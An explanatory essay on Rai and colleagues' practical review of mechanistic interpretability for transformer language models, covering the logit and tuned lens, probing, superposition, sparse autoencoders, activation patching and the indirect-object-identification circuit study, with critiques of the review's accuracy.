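# Rai et al.'s practical review of mechanistic interpretability and the open problems it names

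## What the review covers and how it divides the field

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing the computations inside it. Most of this work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its billions of numerical parameters and produces no explanation of what they do. Researchers try to work this out afterwards, and they often compare the job to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

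On 2 July 2024, Daking Rai, Yilun Zhou, Shi Feng, Abulhair Saparov and Ziyu Yao posted the first version of their survey, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Rai is a doctoral student of Yao's at George Mason University. They wrote it for newcomers, such as doctoral students looking for a first project, and for developers who want to use the methods but haven't followed the literature. Version 4, dated 13 October 2025, has a section on benchmarks that version 1 lacked. Its section numbers also differ from those in earlier versions, so a section number is ambiguous unless the version is given.

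No journal or conference seems to have accepted the review. In February 2026, the *Daking Rai* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed it only as a preprint but gave conference venues for five other papers by Rai. On 14 July 2025, the review's first and last authors taught a tutorial that followed its outline at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Yao and Rai (2025), in *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, describe the tutorial as a way for researchers to pick up the field quickly. Ganguli includes both the review and the tutorial on the reading list for a Stanford course, *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*.

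### The transformer in brief

The models in question are transformers, and the review's vocabulary depends on how they work. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The surname "Dursley" may become "D", "urs" and "ley". The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward sublayer. The attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms the vector at each position separately.

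Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. For a single token position,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward sublayer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they use "activation" for any vector that a component produces while the model processes an input. After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A last step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

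The additions matter more than they might seem to. Applying the equation repeatedly, from the last layer L down to the first, gives

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + f(1)] + [a(2) + f(2)] + … + [a(L) + f(L)]

so the final vector is the original token vector plus a list of separate contributions. An investigator can ask what any one contribution does to the logit of a particular token, or swap one of them for something else and run the rest of the model again. The contributions are not independent, though. Each component computes its output from whatever the earlier ones have left in the stream, so a change in layer 3 can alter what every later layer adds.

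### Features, circuits and universality

Rai and colleagues name three objects of study. One is the feature, a human-understandable property of the input that a model's activations encode. Examples predate the transformer. In 2015 and 2016, researchers studying recurrent networks, an earlier kind of language model, found single neurons that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks or how long the current line was (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

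A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with the induction circuit, which researchers at Anthropic described in a toy transformer in 2021. Given the input "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model should continue with "urs". Two attention heads in different layers carry out this behaviour.

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it. It adds to the residual stream at "urs" the information that "D" came immediately before.
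2. At the second "D", where the model must predict what follows, an induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose stream carries the mark "D came before". The first "urs" matches. The head copies that token's identity into the stream at the current position, which raises the logit of "urs".

In circuit terms, the outputs of the two heads are the nodes, and the path between them through the residual stream is the edge. The first head must come before the second, because the second can match only on information that the first has already written. The mechanism works for any sequence that occurs twice, even one that has no meaning or is not a name. Rai and colleagues use the term "circuit" broadly and include studies that interpret a single head or feed-forward sublayer, as well as studies that trace the general flow of information without isolating a small set of parts.

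Universality, the third object, is the extent to which the same features and circuits appear in different models or tasks. Many of the best-known findings come from toy models or small ones. If features and circuits are universal, researchers can learn something from those findings about large models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, they need to investigate each new model separately for every task, which is harder when models are large. In George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026), Yao remarks that leading models may have hundreds of billions of parameters and that the interpretability community "has not caught up", since many traditional methods do not run efficiently on models of that size.

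### From a question to a method

Rai and colleagues call their design "task-centric". The tasks are research questions that a person might bring to a model, not the tasks the model performs. The reader starts from a question, finds the type of study that fits it, and follows a sequence of steps, each with a choice of techniques and notes on their advantages and drawbacks. They call the scheme a beginner's roadmap.

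A targeted feature study starts with a hypothesis, for example that a model keeps track of whether a sentence is positive or negative, and then tests whether the activations represent that property. In an open-ended study, the investigator has no particular property in mind, so they collect information about activations first and then work out what they encode. A circuit study starts from either a behaviour to explain or a component to interpret, and starting from a behaviour takes more steps. To study universality, the investigator chooses whether to compare features or circuits, and whether to compare them across models or across tasks, then carries out the relevant feature or circuit study in each setting. Every study ends with an evaluation of the result.

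The review is less purely question-first than that label suggests. A long section arranged by technique precedes the roadmap, and the case studies after it retell published work as examples of the roadmap's routes. This arrangement is probably sensible, since the same technique serves several kinds of study and the review would otherwise have to explain it several times. However, a reader who wants to know how far to trust one technique has to look in more than one place.

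Other surveys of the same period have different aims. Javier Ferrando and colleagues wrote a technical primer in 2024 on the inner workings of transformer language models, with an inventory of known mechanisms. It suits readers who want to learn how the models work more than those planning a study. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, organise their review around what reverse engineering can contribute to keeping AI systems safe and in line with human values. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), 29 authors in all, pool their views on the field's obstacles. These include methods that need both conceptual and practical improvement, uncertainty about how to apply them to particular goals, and social and institutional questions around the research. Both of these reviews appeared in *Transactions on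 Machine Learning Research*. Sharkey and colleagues are the better guide for deciding which problem most needs solving, while Rai and colleagues are more useful to someone who already has a problem and needs to know what to do next.

Newer surveys focus more on whether and how interpretability findings can be used. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues complain that existing reviews mostly treat the field as an observational science and offer no systematic framework for acting on what it finds. This is half right about Rai and colleagues, who devote a whole family of techniques to intervening on a model, but mainly to discover what a component does and only secondarily to improve the model. Barez and colleagues, including Yao, go further and question whether understanding a model makes it safer at all, an assumption they call largely untested.

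### What counts as mechanistic

All of these surveys have to decide which studies to include, and the field's name is little help because people use the word "mechanistic" differently. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four senses of the word. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms linking input to output through a model's intermediate activations. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. One covers anything the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the other covers all interpretability research on AI. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, whom they cite, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network.

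Their explanation is historical. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in 2020, in work at OpenAI on image-recognition networks. Interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classification but reveal little about the steps the network takes to reach it, so "mechanistic" marked a real difference. In 2021 the same line of research, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. The difference was much harder to see there, because specialists in language processing had been publishing on the internals of such models since at least 2016 and had held a dedicated workshop since 2018. They already used attention maps, studies of individual neurons, and probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict from activations whether a given feature is present. The newcomers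 often came from outside the discipline, many of them out of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers that the older group did not read.

Established researchers resented this and complained in public that the new community would "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of the 2018 workshop, criticized one paper for ignoring about five years of work that included direct precedents and better baselines. Social media posts are weak evidence of duplication, since they mostly show that people were annoyed. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer better evidence by comparing methods. Probing had already gone through a crisis in which badly designed experiments seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and researchers had learned to check their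 findings by intervening on the model. Several years later, critics were asking for the same causal checks on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace these autoencoders back to 1990s research on sparse coding.

The boundary could also produce strange results. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique replaces a component's activation with one from another run to measure the effect on the output. Nanda credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

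The charge of rediscovery does not apply to all of the newer work, however. Earlier researchers had catalogued attention heads one at a time, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that work on the induction circuit went further by explaining how two heads work together. They also find that the newer community uses causal tests to support its claims about attention heads more often than earlier researchers did, and they credit the newer community with much of the field's current popularity.

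Some researchers have responded by tightening the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept only explanations that meet four conditions, which the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, yield falsifiable predictions, and trace each step of a continuous causal chain. Such conditions exclude many explanations. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that if an explanation must run all the way from input to output, even induction heads fall short, because one would still have to explain how the model recognises that a sequence is repeating and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it. Barez and colleagues set a looser standard, requiring engagement with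 the model's internals and a causal claim based on intervention. A probe alone does not qualify, but it becomes part of a mechanistic study once someone manipulates the direction it has found.

Rai and colleagues adopt the broad technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, which includes any work that seeks to describe a model's internals, and they urge the community to draw on related research that does not use the label. Their review has a narrower plan, built around features, circuits and universality, which come from the programme that Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. That programme works bottom-up, from small units such as neurons to the behaviour of the whole model, whereas a top-down approach starts with behaviour or coarse components and works inwards. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches blur in practice. They place probing and attention maps outside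 the survey's focus, although both describe a model's internals, and refer readers to a 2022 survey by Belinkov for the details of probing.

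## Evidence from reading a model's activations

An investigator can study what a model's activations encode by recording them as the model processes text, without altering the model. Rai and colleagues cover three main methods. Vocabulary projection turns an activation into scores for tokens, a probe tests for a feature that the investigator has chosen, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activation into parts that a person can try to label. None of these methods shows by itself that the model uses the encoded information.

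### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final vector in the residual stream. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's matrix to the vectors from earlier layers too. This is the logit lens:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l)) W_U

Here LayerNorm is the model's normalisation step and W_U is the unembedding matrix, so the output is a set of logits. If "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread" score highest, the activation probably encodes something about breakfast. Applying the lens at each layer shows how the prediction develops.

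The final vector is a sum of contributions from every layer, so the logit lens in effect keeps the contributions up to layer l and sets the rest to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons this can fail. Later layers may add nearly the same vector for every input, and the unembedding matrix works properly only when that vector has been added. Layers may also encode the same feature along different directions, while the matrix fits only the last layer's encoding.

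In BLOOM and OPT 125M, they found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model was predicting a repeat of each token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

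Their repair, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix A(l) converts layer l's encoding into the last layer's. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct next token, training does little to make it learn information that the model lacks. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the lens's predictions were more accurate and much less biased.

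A learned translation could still pick up information that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, which is better evidence that the model uses this information than the lens's accuracy alone.

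Rai and colleagues regard vocabulary projection as lightweight and useful, but unreliable in early layers unless the investigator adds translators. Even with translators, they note, the method finds only information that bears on the tokens a model may produce. For example, a model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food" has probably encoded that "nourriture" is French. But "French" is unlikely to appear among the top tokens, because the model is not about to output it.

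### What a probe can establish

Researchers can test for a property like this directly with a probe. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations. For each feature, they labelled examples, recorded the activations of neurons in the feed-forward layers, and trained a linear classifier that could use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the classifier had to detect the feature from a single neuron. They then measured the classifier's performance on text not used in training.

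Which neuron a probe finds depends on the examples in its dataset. If the dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, the probe may find a neuron for people in general. If it contrasts politicians only with other people, the neuron may respond to anything political. A probe's errors can also help identify what it has found. If a probe for French rarely gives false alarms but misses many cases, it may have found something narrower, such as French nouns.

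Even a nearly perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the survey on probing that Rai and colleagues recommend, explains that researchers train the model and the probe on different tasks, and that the probe's accuracy depends only on the activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. For example, if one direction in a layer separates past tense from present tense, a probe can read the tense from that direction even if no later layer does. The information may be there because it correlates with something the model needs, or because it was in the input and no layer removed it.

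Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They built training sets in which a property such as tense had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well from models trained on these sets as from models whose task required it.

A powerful probe may also memorize the labels. To check for this, researchers train the probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real ones. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to do well on this measure and that more complex probes often do badly despite high accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a simple probe.

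After probing, Gurnee and colleagues set a French-detecting neuron to zero in the smallest model, and the model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average. The largest model barely depended on its own French-detecting neuron, since the same experiment raised its loss by only 0.2%. Rai and colleagues therefore treat probing as an established way to test whether a feature is present, but not as evidence that the model uses it. Probing also requires labelled data and a guess about what to look for.

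### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If each neuron encoded one feature, an open-ended search would only require labeling each neuron. The architecture gives this idea some support. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains that feed-forward layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that arbitrary directions lack. The residual stream has no such step, so there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

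Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words such as "prime factors" and found many neurons that seemed to detect them almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Looking only at the strongest activations would have hidden this. For one neuron, 16 of the top 20 in a very large corpus came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

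The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. Features packed this way interfere, because each active feature slightly changes the readings for others. The interference stays small if only a few features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024) traces the modern idea to earlier work on embeddings.

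Much of the direct evidence for superposition comes from small artificial networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less certain that the geometric patterns they had found would. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in a real language model, where three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security" and to other things. No single neuron identifies the phrase reliably, but the sum of the three activations does so almost perfectly.

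A probe that needs several neurons does not prove superposition. A model without superposition might represent athletes with one neuron for each sport, and a probe for "athlete" would then need all of those neurons. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition by giving each feature its own entry in a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of strengths, f(h), and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation, ĥ:

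f(h) = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

The function g sets negative values to zero, the W's are learned matrices, and the b's are learned offsets. W_dec holds the dictionary, with one direction for each entry. For each activation, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm (the sum of the strengths) times λ, a number the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy the activation, since f(h) is longer than h.

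Take an activation of (3, 4) and a dictionary with three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), leaving the offsets out. The first two entries reproduce the activation exactly at strengths 3 and 4. The third does so alone at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With λ = 1, the costs are:

| Strengths of the three entries | Squared error | L1 cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
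| 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours the single entry, as intended, but it also lowers that entry's strength from the correct value of 5 to 4.5. At strength s the total is (5 − s)² + s, which is lowest at s = 4.5, so the SAE reconstructs (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). Rai and colleagues call this feature suppression. In this simple setting, the penalty takes 0.5 off any strength, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. An entry that should have strength 1 loses half of it, while one that should have strength 50 loses 1%.

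Greater sparsity can increase reconstruction loss, as it does in this example, where the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. Rai and colleagues mistakenly write that greater sparsity "can reduce reconstruction loss" when explaining why the two objectives can conflict. If it reduced the loss, there would be no conflict.

Several variants avoid suppression by changing how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the L1 penalty, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder takes the dot product of (3, 4) with each entry, the strengths are 3, 4 and 5, and TopK with K = 1 keeps only the 5, at its full value. JumpReLU SAEs remove strengths below a learned threshold and leave the others unchanged. Gated SAEs determine which entries are active and how strong they are in separate steps, and penalise only the first step.

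### Splitting, absorption and composition

Even with the right strengths, an SAE can learn the wrong dictionary. In feature splitting, a general feature such as punctuation breaks up into separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. In absorption, the general entry remains but fails to fire in some cases where it should. An entry for words that begin with "E" might fire on all of them except "Elephant", because the entry for elephants now carries that information too. The SAE then needs to activate only one entry instead of two, but anyone who relied on the "E" entry would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the word's first letter.

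In composition, one entry merges features that should be separate, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". In the worked example, if the model uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) as separate features, the correct description has a penalty of 7, but training will favour the blend because its penalty is 5. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises evidence that such blends are common. Researchers trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary and found that many entries break down into more basic "meta-latents".

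A Matryoshka SAE counters these defects by training several nested dictionaries together. The smallest must reconstruct the activation using only its own entries, and each larger one adds more. General features must therefore work without specialised ones, which makes it harder for a later "elephant" entry to take over part of an earlier "E" entry.

A dictionary may also reproduce activations well without capturing the features that affect the model's output. The end-to-end SAE addresses this by inserting the reconstructed activation into the model during training and minimising the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original one. This favours such features, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reaches its predictions through the same internal computation.

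### Proxies for a good dictionary

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by proxies. Rai and colleagues describe reconstruction loss as the usual proxy for faithfulness. To judge interpretability, people read the text that activates a learned feature and rate their confidence in an explanation of it. One influential study used a scale from 0 to 3. Language models can also write and score the explanations. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the features remains an open question despite these methods.

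*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem is worse than Rai et al.'s review implies. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. The artificial features were random directions that occurred independently, which real features probably are not, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The test does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well with a largely wrong dictionary.

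TopK did even better when every feature was equally common, recovering 99.9%. It had an advantage, since the researchers set K to the true average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at K = 20 to 23.4% at K = 50.

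Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from real language models while limiting what parts of each SAE could learn. In one version, the dictionary entries had to stay close to their random starting directions. In others, either the dictionary or the encoder weights were frozen at their random initial values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model through its features. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that normal SAEs have found the model's own features, though the results don't prove that normal SAEs learned nothing. The dictionary an SAE learns is also unstable. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites work in which SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

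Lamsiyah and colleagues respond by separating claims that the usual proxies do not distinguish. An SAE may recover a known set of features, produce entries with accurate descriptions, identify what the model computes, or help with a practical task, and success at one does not establish success at another. They advise starting with a supervised probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable vocabulary would help to explore many questions.

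Other researchers are changing what they decompose. Transcoders imitate the computation from a component's input to its output, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation. *How To Open the Black Box* also lists methods that look for groups of neurons that encode a concept together. Another approach it lists is to train transformers with most of their weights at zero, which is meant to make them easier to interpret from the start.

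### Are features linear?

Linear probes and SAEs both depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features correspond to directions in activation space and that an activation is a sum of such features. In word embeddings, for example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between those for "king" and "queen". In language models, researchers have found directions for features such as sentiment, truth and refusal.

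Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some features do not fit on a single line. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. An ordinary SAE has to split the weekday circle into several entries, none of which represents the whole feature.

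Chris Olah replied that a feature with several dimensions is still linear in the mathematical sense. The circle lies in a plane, and the model can add that plane's contribution to the rest of the activation. Existing methods should therefore work with a slight change. Rai and colleagues date this reply to 2023, which cannot be right if it answers a 2024 paper. Olah's argument keeps the hypothesis but loosens it from "one feature, one direction" to "one feature, one subspace". Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer SAEs that follow this idea and look for subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions.

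Róbert Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks stored the tokens of a sequence by magnitude rather than direction, in what the researchers called an "onion" representation. Suppose the network adds together three token vectors of lengths 100, 10 and 1. All three can point in the same direction, so no projection picks out the third. To recover it, one has to identify the largest vector, subtract it, and then do the same with the next. This contradicts even the looser version of the linear representation hypothesis. It is evidence that neural networks can learn such representations, but not that large transformers do. Rai and colleagues call for more research, which seems right given how much feature analysis depends on the hypothesis.

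### From concepts to propositions

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not show which propositions a model represents. In Rai and colleagues' example, finding a feature for killing doesn't reveal whether a model represents "I support killing humans" or "I oppose killing humans", and safety depends on that difference. They therefore ask researchers to decode whole propositions.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Conceptual interpretability can find "cat" in a model's activations, while propositional interpretability would find "the cat sat on the mat". The main difficulty is working out which concepts go together. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a list of active features might include both people and both countries without showing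 who lives where. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models use binding vectors to link each person to the right place.

Later work by Feng and colleagues used this structure to build a propositional probe. It first detects names and countries separately, then uses the binding between them to produce a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers considers this a real step but far from what he calls thought logging, which would keep a running record of a system's beliefs and goals, including ones nobody anticipated. The probe can report only the kinds of statement its designers prepared it for. A thought log would also have to separate the propositions a model accepts from those it represents only because they appear in the text. A model that reads "I support killing humans" must encode that sentence whatever its own dispositions are.

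## Evidence from intervening on a model and tracing its circuits

Researchers test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation during a run and observing the output. Rai and colleagues describe this as a comparison of three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour under study, such as "The capital city of France is", which the model completes with "Paris". The corrupt run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The capital city of Italy is". In the patched run, the researcher repeats one of these two runs but gives one component the activation it had in the other.

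### Noising and denoising

Noising starts from the clean run and inserts a corrupt activation. If the model's preference for "Paris" falls, the component is necessary for the answer. Denoising starts from the corrupt run and inserts a clean activation. If "Paris" returns, the component is sufficient to restore the answer. This sufficiency is limited because both prompts have a capital city as their answer, so the rest of the model can supply the information that the answer is a capital.

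Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising only one restores nothing. A researcher who runs just one of the tests can therefore miss components that matter.

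Rai and colleagues illustrate noising with the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which GPT-2 should continue with "are". They measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which is 0.25 in the clean run and −0.3 in the corrupt run, with "key" instead of "keys". They then patch the output of layer 10's attention heads in two ways. A node patch sends the corrupt value to everything downstream. An edge patch, also called path patching, sends it only to the feed-forward sublayer of layer 11, while every other component receives the clean value. The patched runs score 0.05 and −0.01 respectively, which is 36% and 47% of the way from the clean score to the corrupt one. The layer-10 heads therefore matter, but some information about the noun must reach the output by other routes.

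Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between two words' logits because this cancels out the effect of components that raise both equally. The probability of the correct word alone can also fail to reveal components that suppress it.

### Choosing a replacement

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, and random-noise ablation adds noise to it. Both can produce values that never occurred in training, so a drop in performance may show only that the model handles unusual activations badly. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found zero ablation noisy and suggested that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant.

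Mean ablation keeps that constant by inserting the component's average activation over many prompts. The average can still be abnormal. In some models, for example, the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which corresponds to no day. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation from a single other prompt, so the replacement is a value the component does produce, though it may still fit badly with the rest of the run.

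Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that both methods remove only the information in a component that varies between the prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, the information that a name should come next remains.

A feature may also occupy only some directions in an activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) in the clean run and (0.4, 2.2) in the corrupt run, and the feature lies along (0.6, 0.8). Its value is 5 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupt run. Changing the 5 to a 2 and leaving the perpendicular direction alone gives (1.2, 1.6), so changing this one feature changes both numbers in the activation.

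Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such directions. The researcher proposes a variable, such as whether the subject is plural, and works out how the output should change if that variable took its value from another prompt. DAS then learns a rotation of the activation space in which swapping k coordinates produces the predicted output as often as possible. The method requires many pairs of prompts and a lot of computation.

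Because DAS searches for directions that produce the intended effect, it may find some that the model does not normally use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, recount a dispute about this. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. Their reply supports using DAS as a tool for control, but it doesn't show that the model normally computes its answer this way.

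### A circuit study in five steps

Rai and colleagues divide a circuit study into five steps: choose a behaviour and a dataset, define the model's parts and connections, locate the important ones, interpret them, and evaluate the result. Their case study is Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In their main example, the prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary".

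Wang and colleagues built the dataset by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, reports an accuracy of about 80% for GPT-2 Small. Both figures can be right, because the 99.3% compares only the two names, and some other word may score higher than both.

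Wang and colleagues treated each attention head at each token position as a separate node. They left out the feed-forward sublayers and the normalisation steps. To find the important heads, they used path patching with sentences containing three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that influenced those, and continued backwards through the model. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Its main parts work as follows, in the order the model runs them.

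1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads provide the same information by another route, with help from previous-token heads.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last token, attend to the earlier names. The S-inhibition heads' output turns them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

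Each of these roles began as a hypothesis. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues first found that the heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test copying directly, they took the residual stream at a name, computed what the head would write if it attended only to that name, and converted the result into token scores. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name appeared among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

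They also varied the names and their positions separately to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Both the name and the position matter, but position matters more. The heads mostly pass on a pointer to where "John" first appeared. This was an unexpected role for induction heads, which researchers knew for copying tokens in repeated sequences.

The search that found the 26 heads took several rounds, although Rai and colleagues describe it only as path patching each head's route to the output. Eight of the heads turned up when Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers to check for copies they had missed. The correct name's lead fell by just 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. They suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Two further heads make the correct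 answer less likely, which may help the model avoid confident mistakes.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it and measuring the correct name's average lead. Below, F(M) is this average lead in the full model and F(C) is the average lead in the circuit alone.

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Compare F(C) with F(M) | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the lead |
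| Completeness | Remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compare the two | Small differences for random sets and whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets chosen by a search |
| Minimality | For each node, find a set of other nodes whose removal makes this one matter | Every node changes the lead by at least 1% of F(M) |

Completeness is needed because a model may contain two parallel circuits for one task, and either alone would be faithful. If a researcher finds only one of them and then removes it, the full model can still perform the task using the other, but nothing remains of the researcher's version.

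The worst completeness result, 3.09, is 87% of the full model's lead, so the circuit misses something important. Rai and colleagues describe the completeness test only in terms of random ablation, which the IOI circuit passes, and do not report the scores. Someone who relied on their account might think the circuit did much better than it did. Faithfulness alone also establishes little. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its lead differed from the full model's by only 0.1, a smaller gap than the 26-head circuit's. Yet random ablations easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

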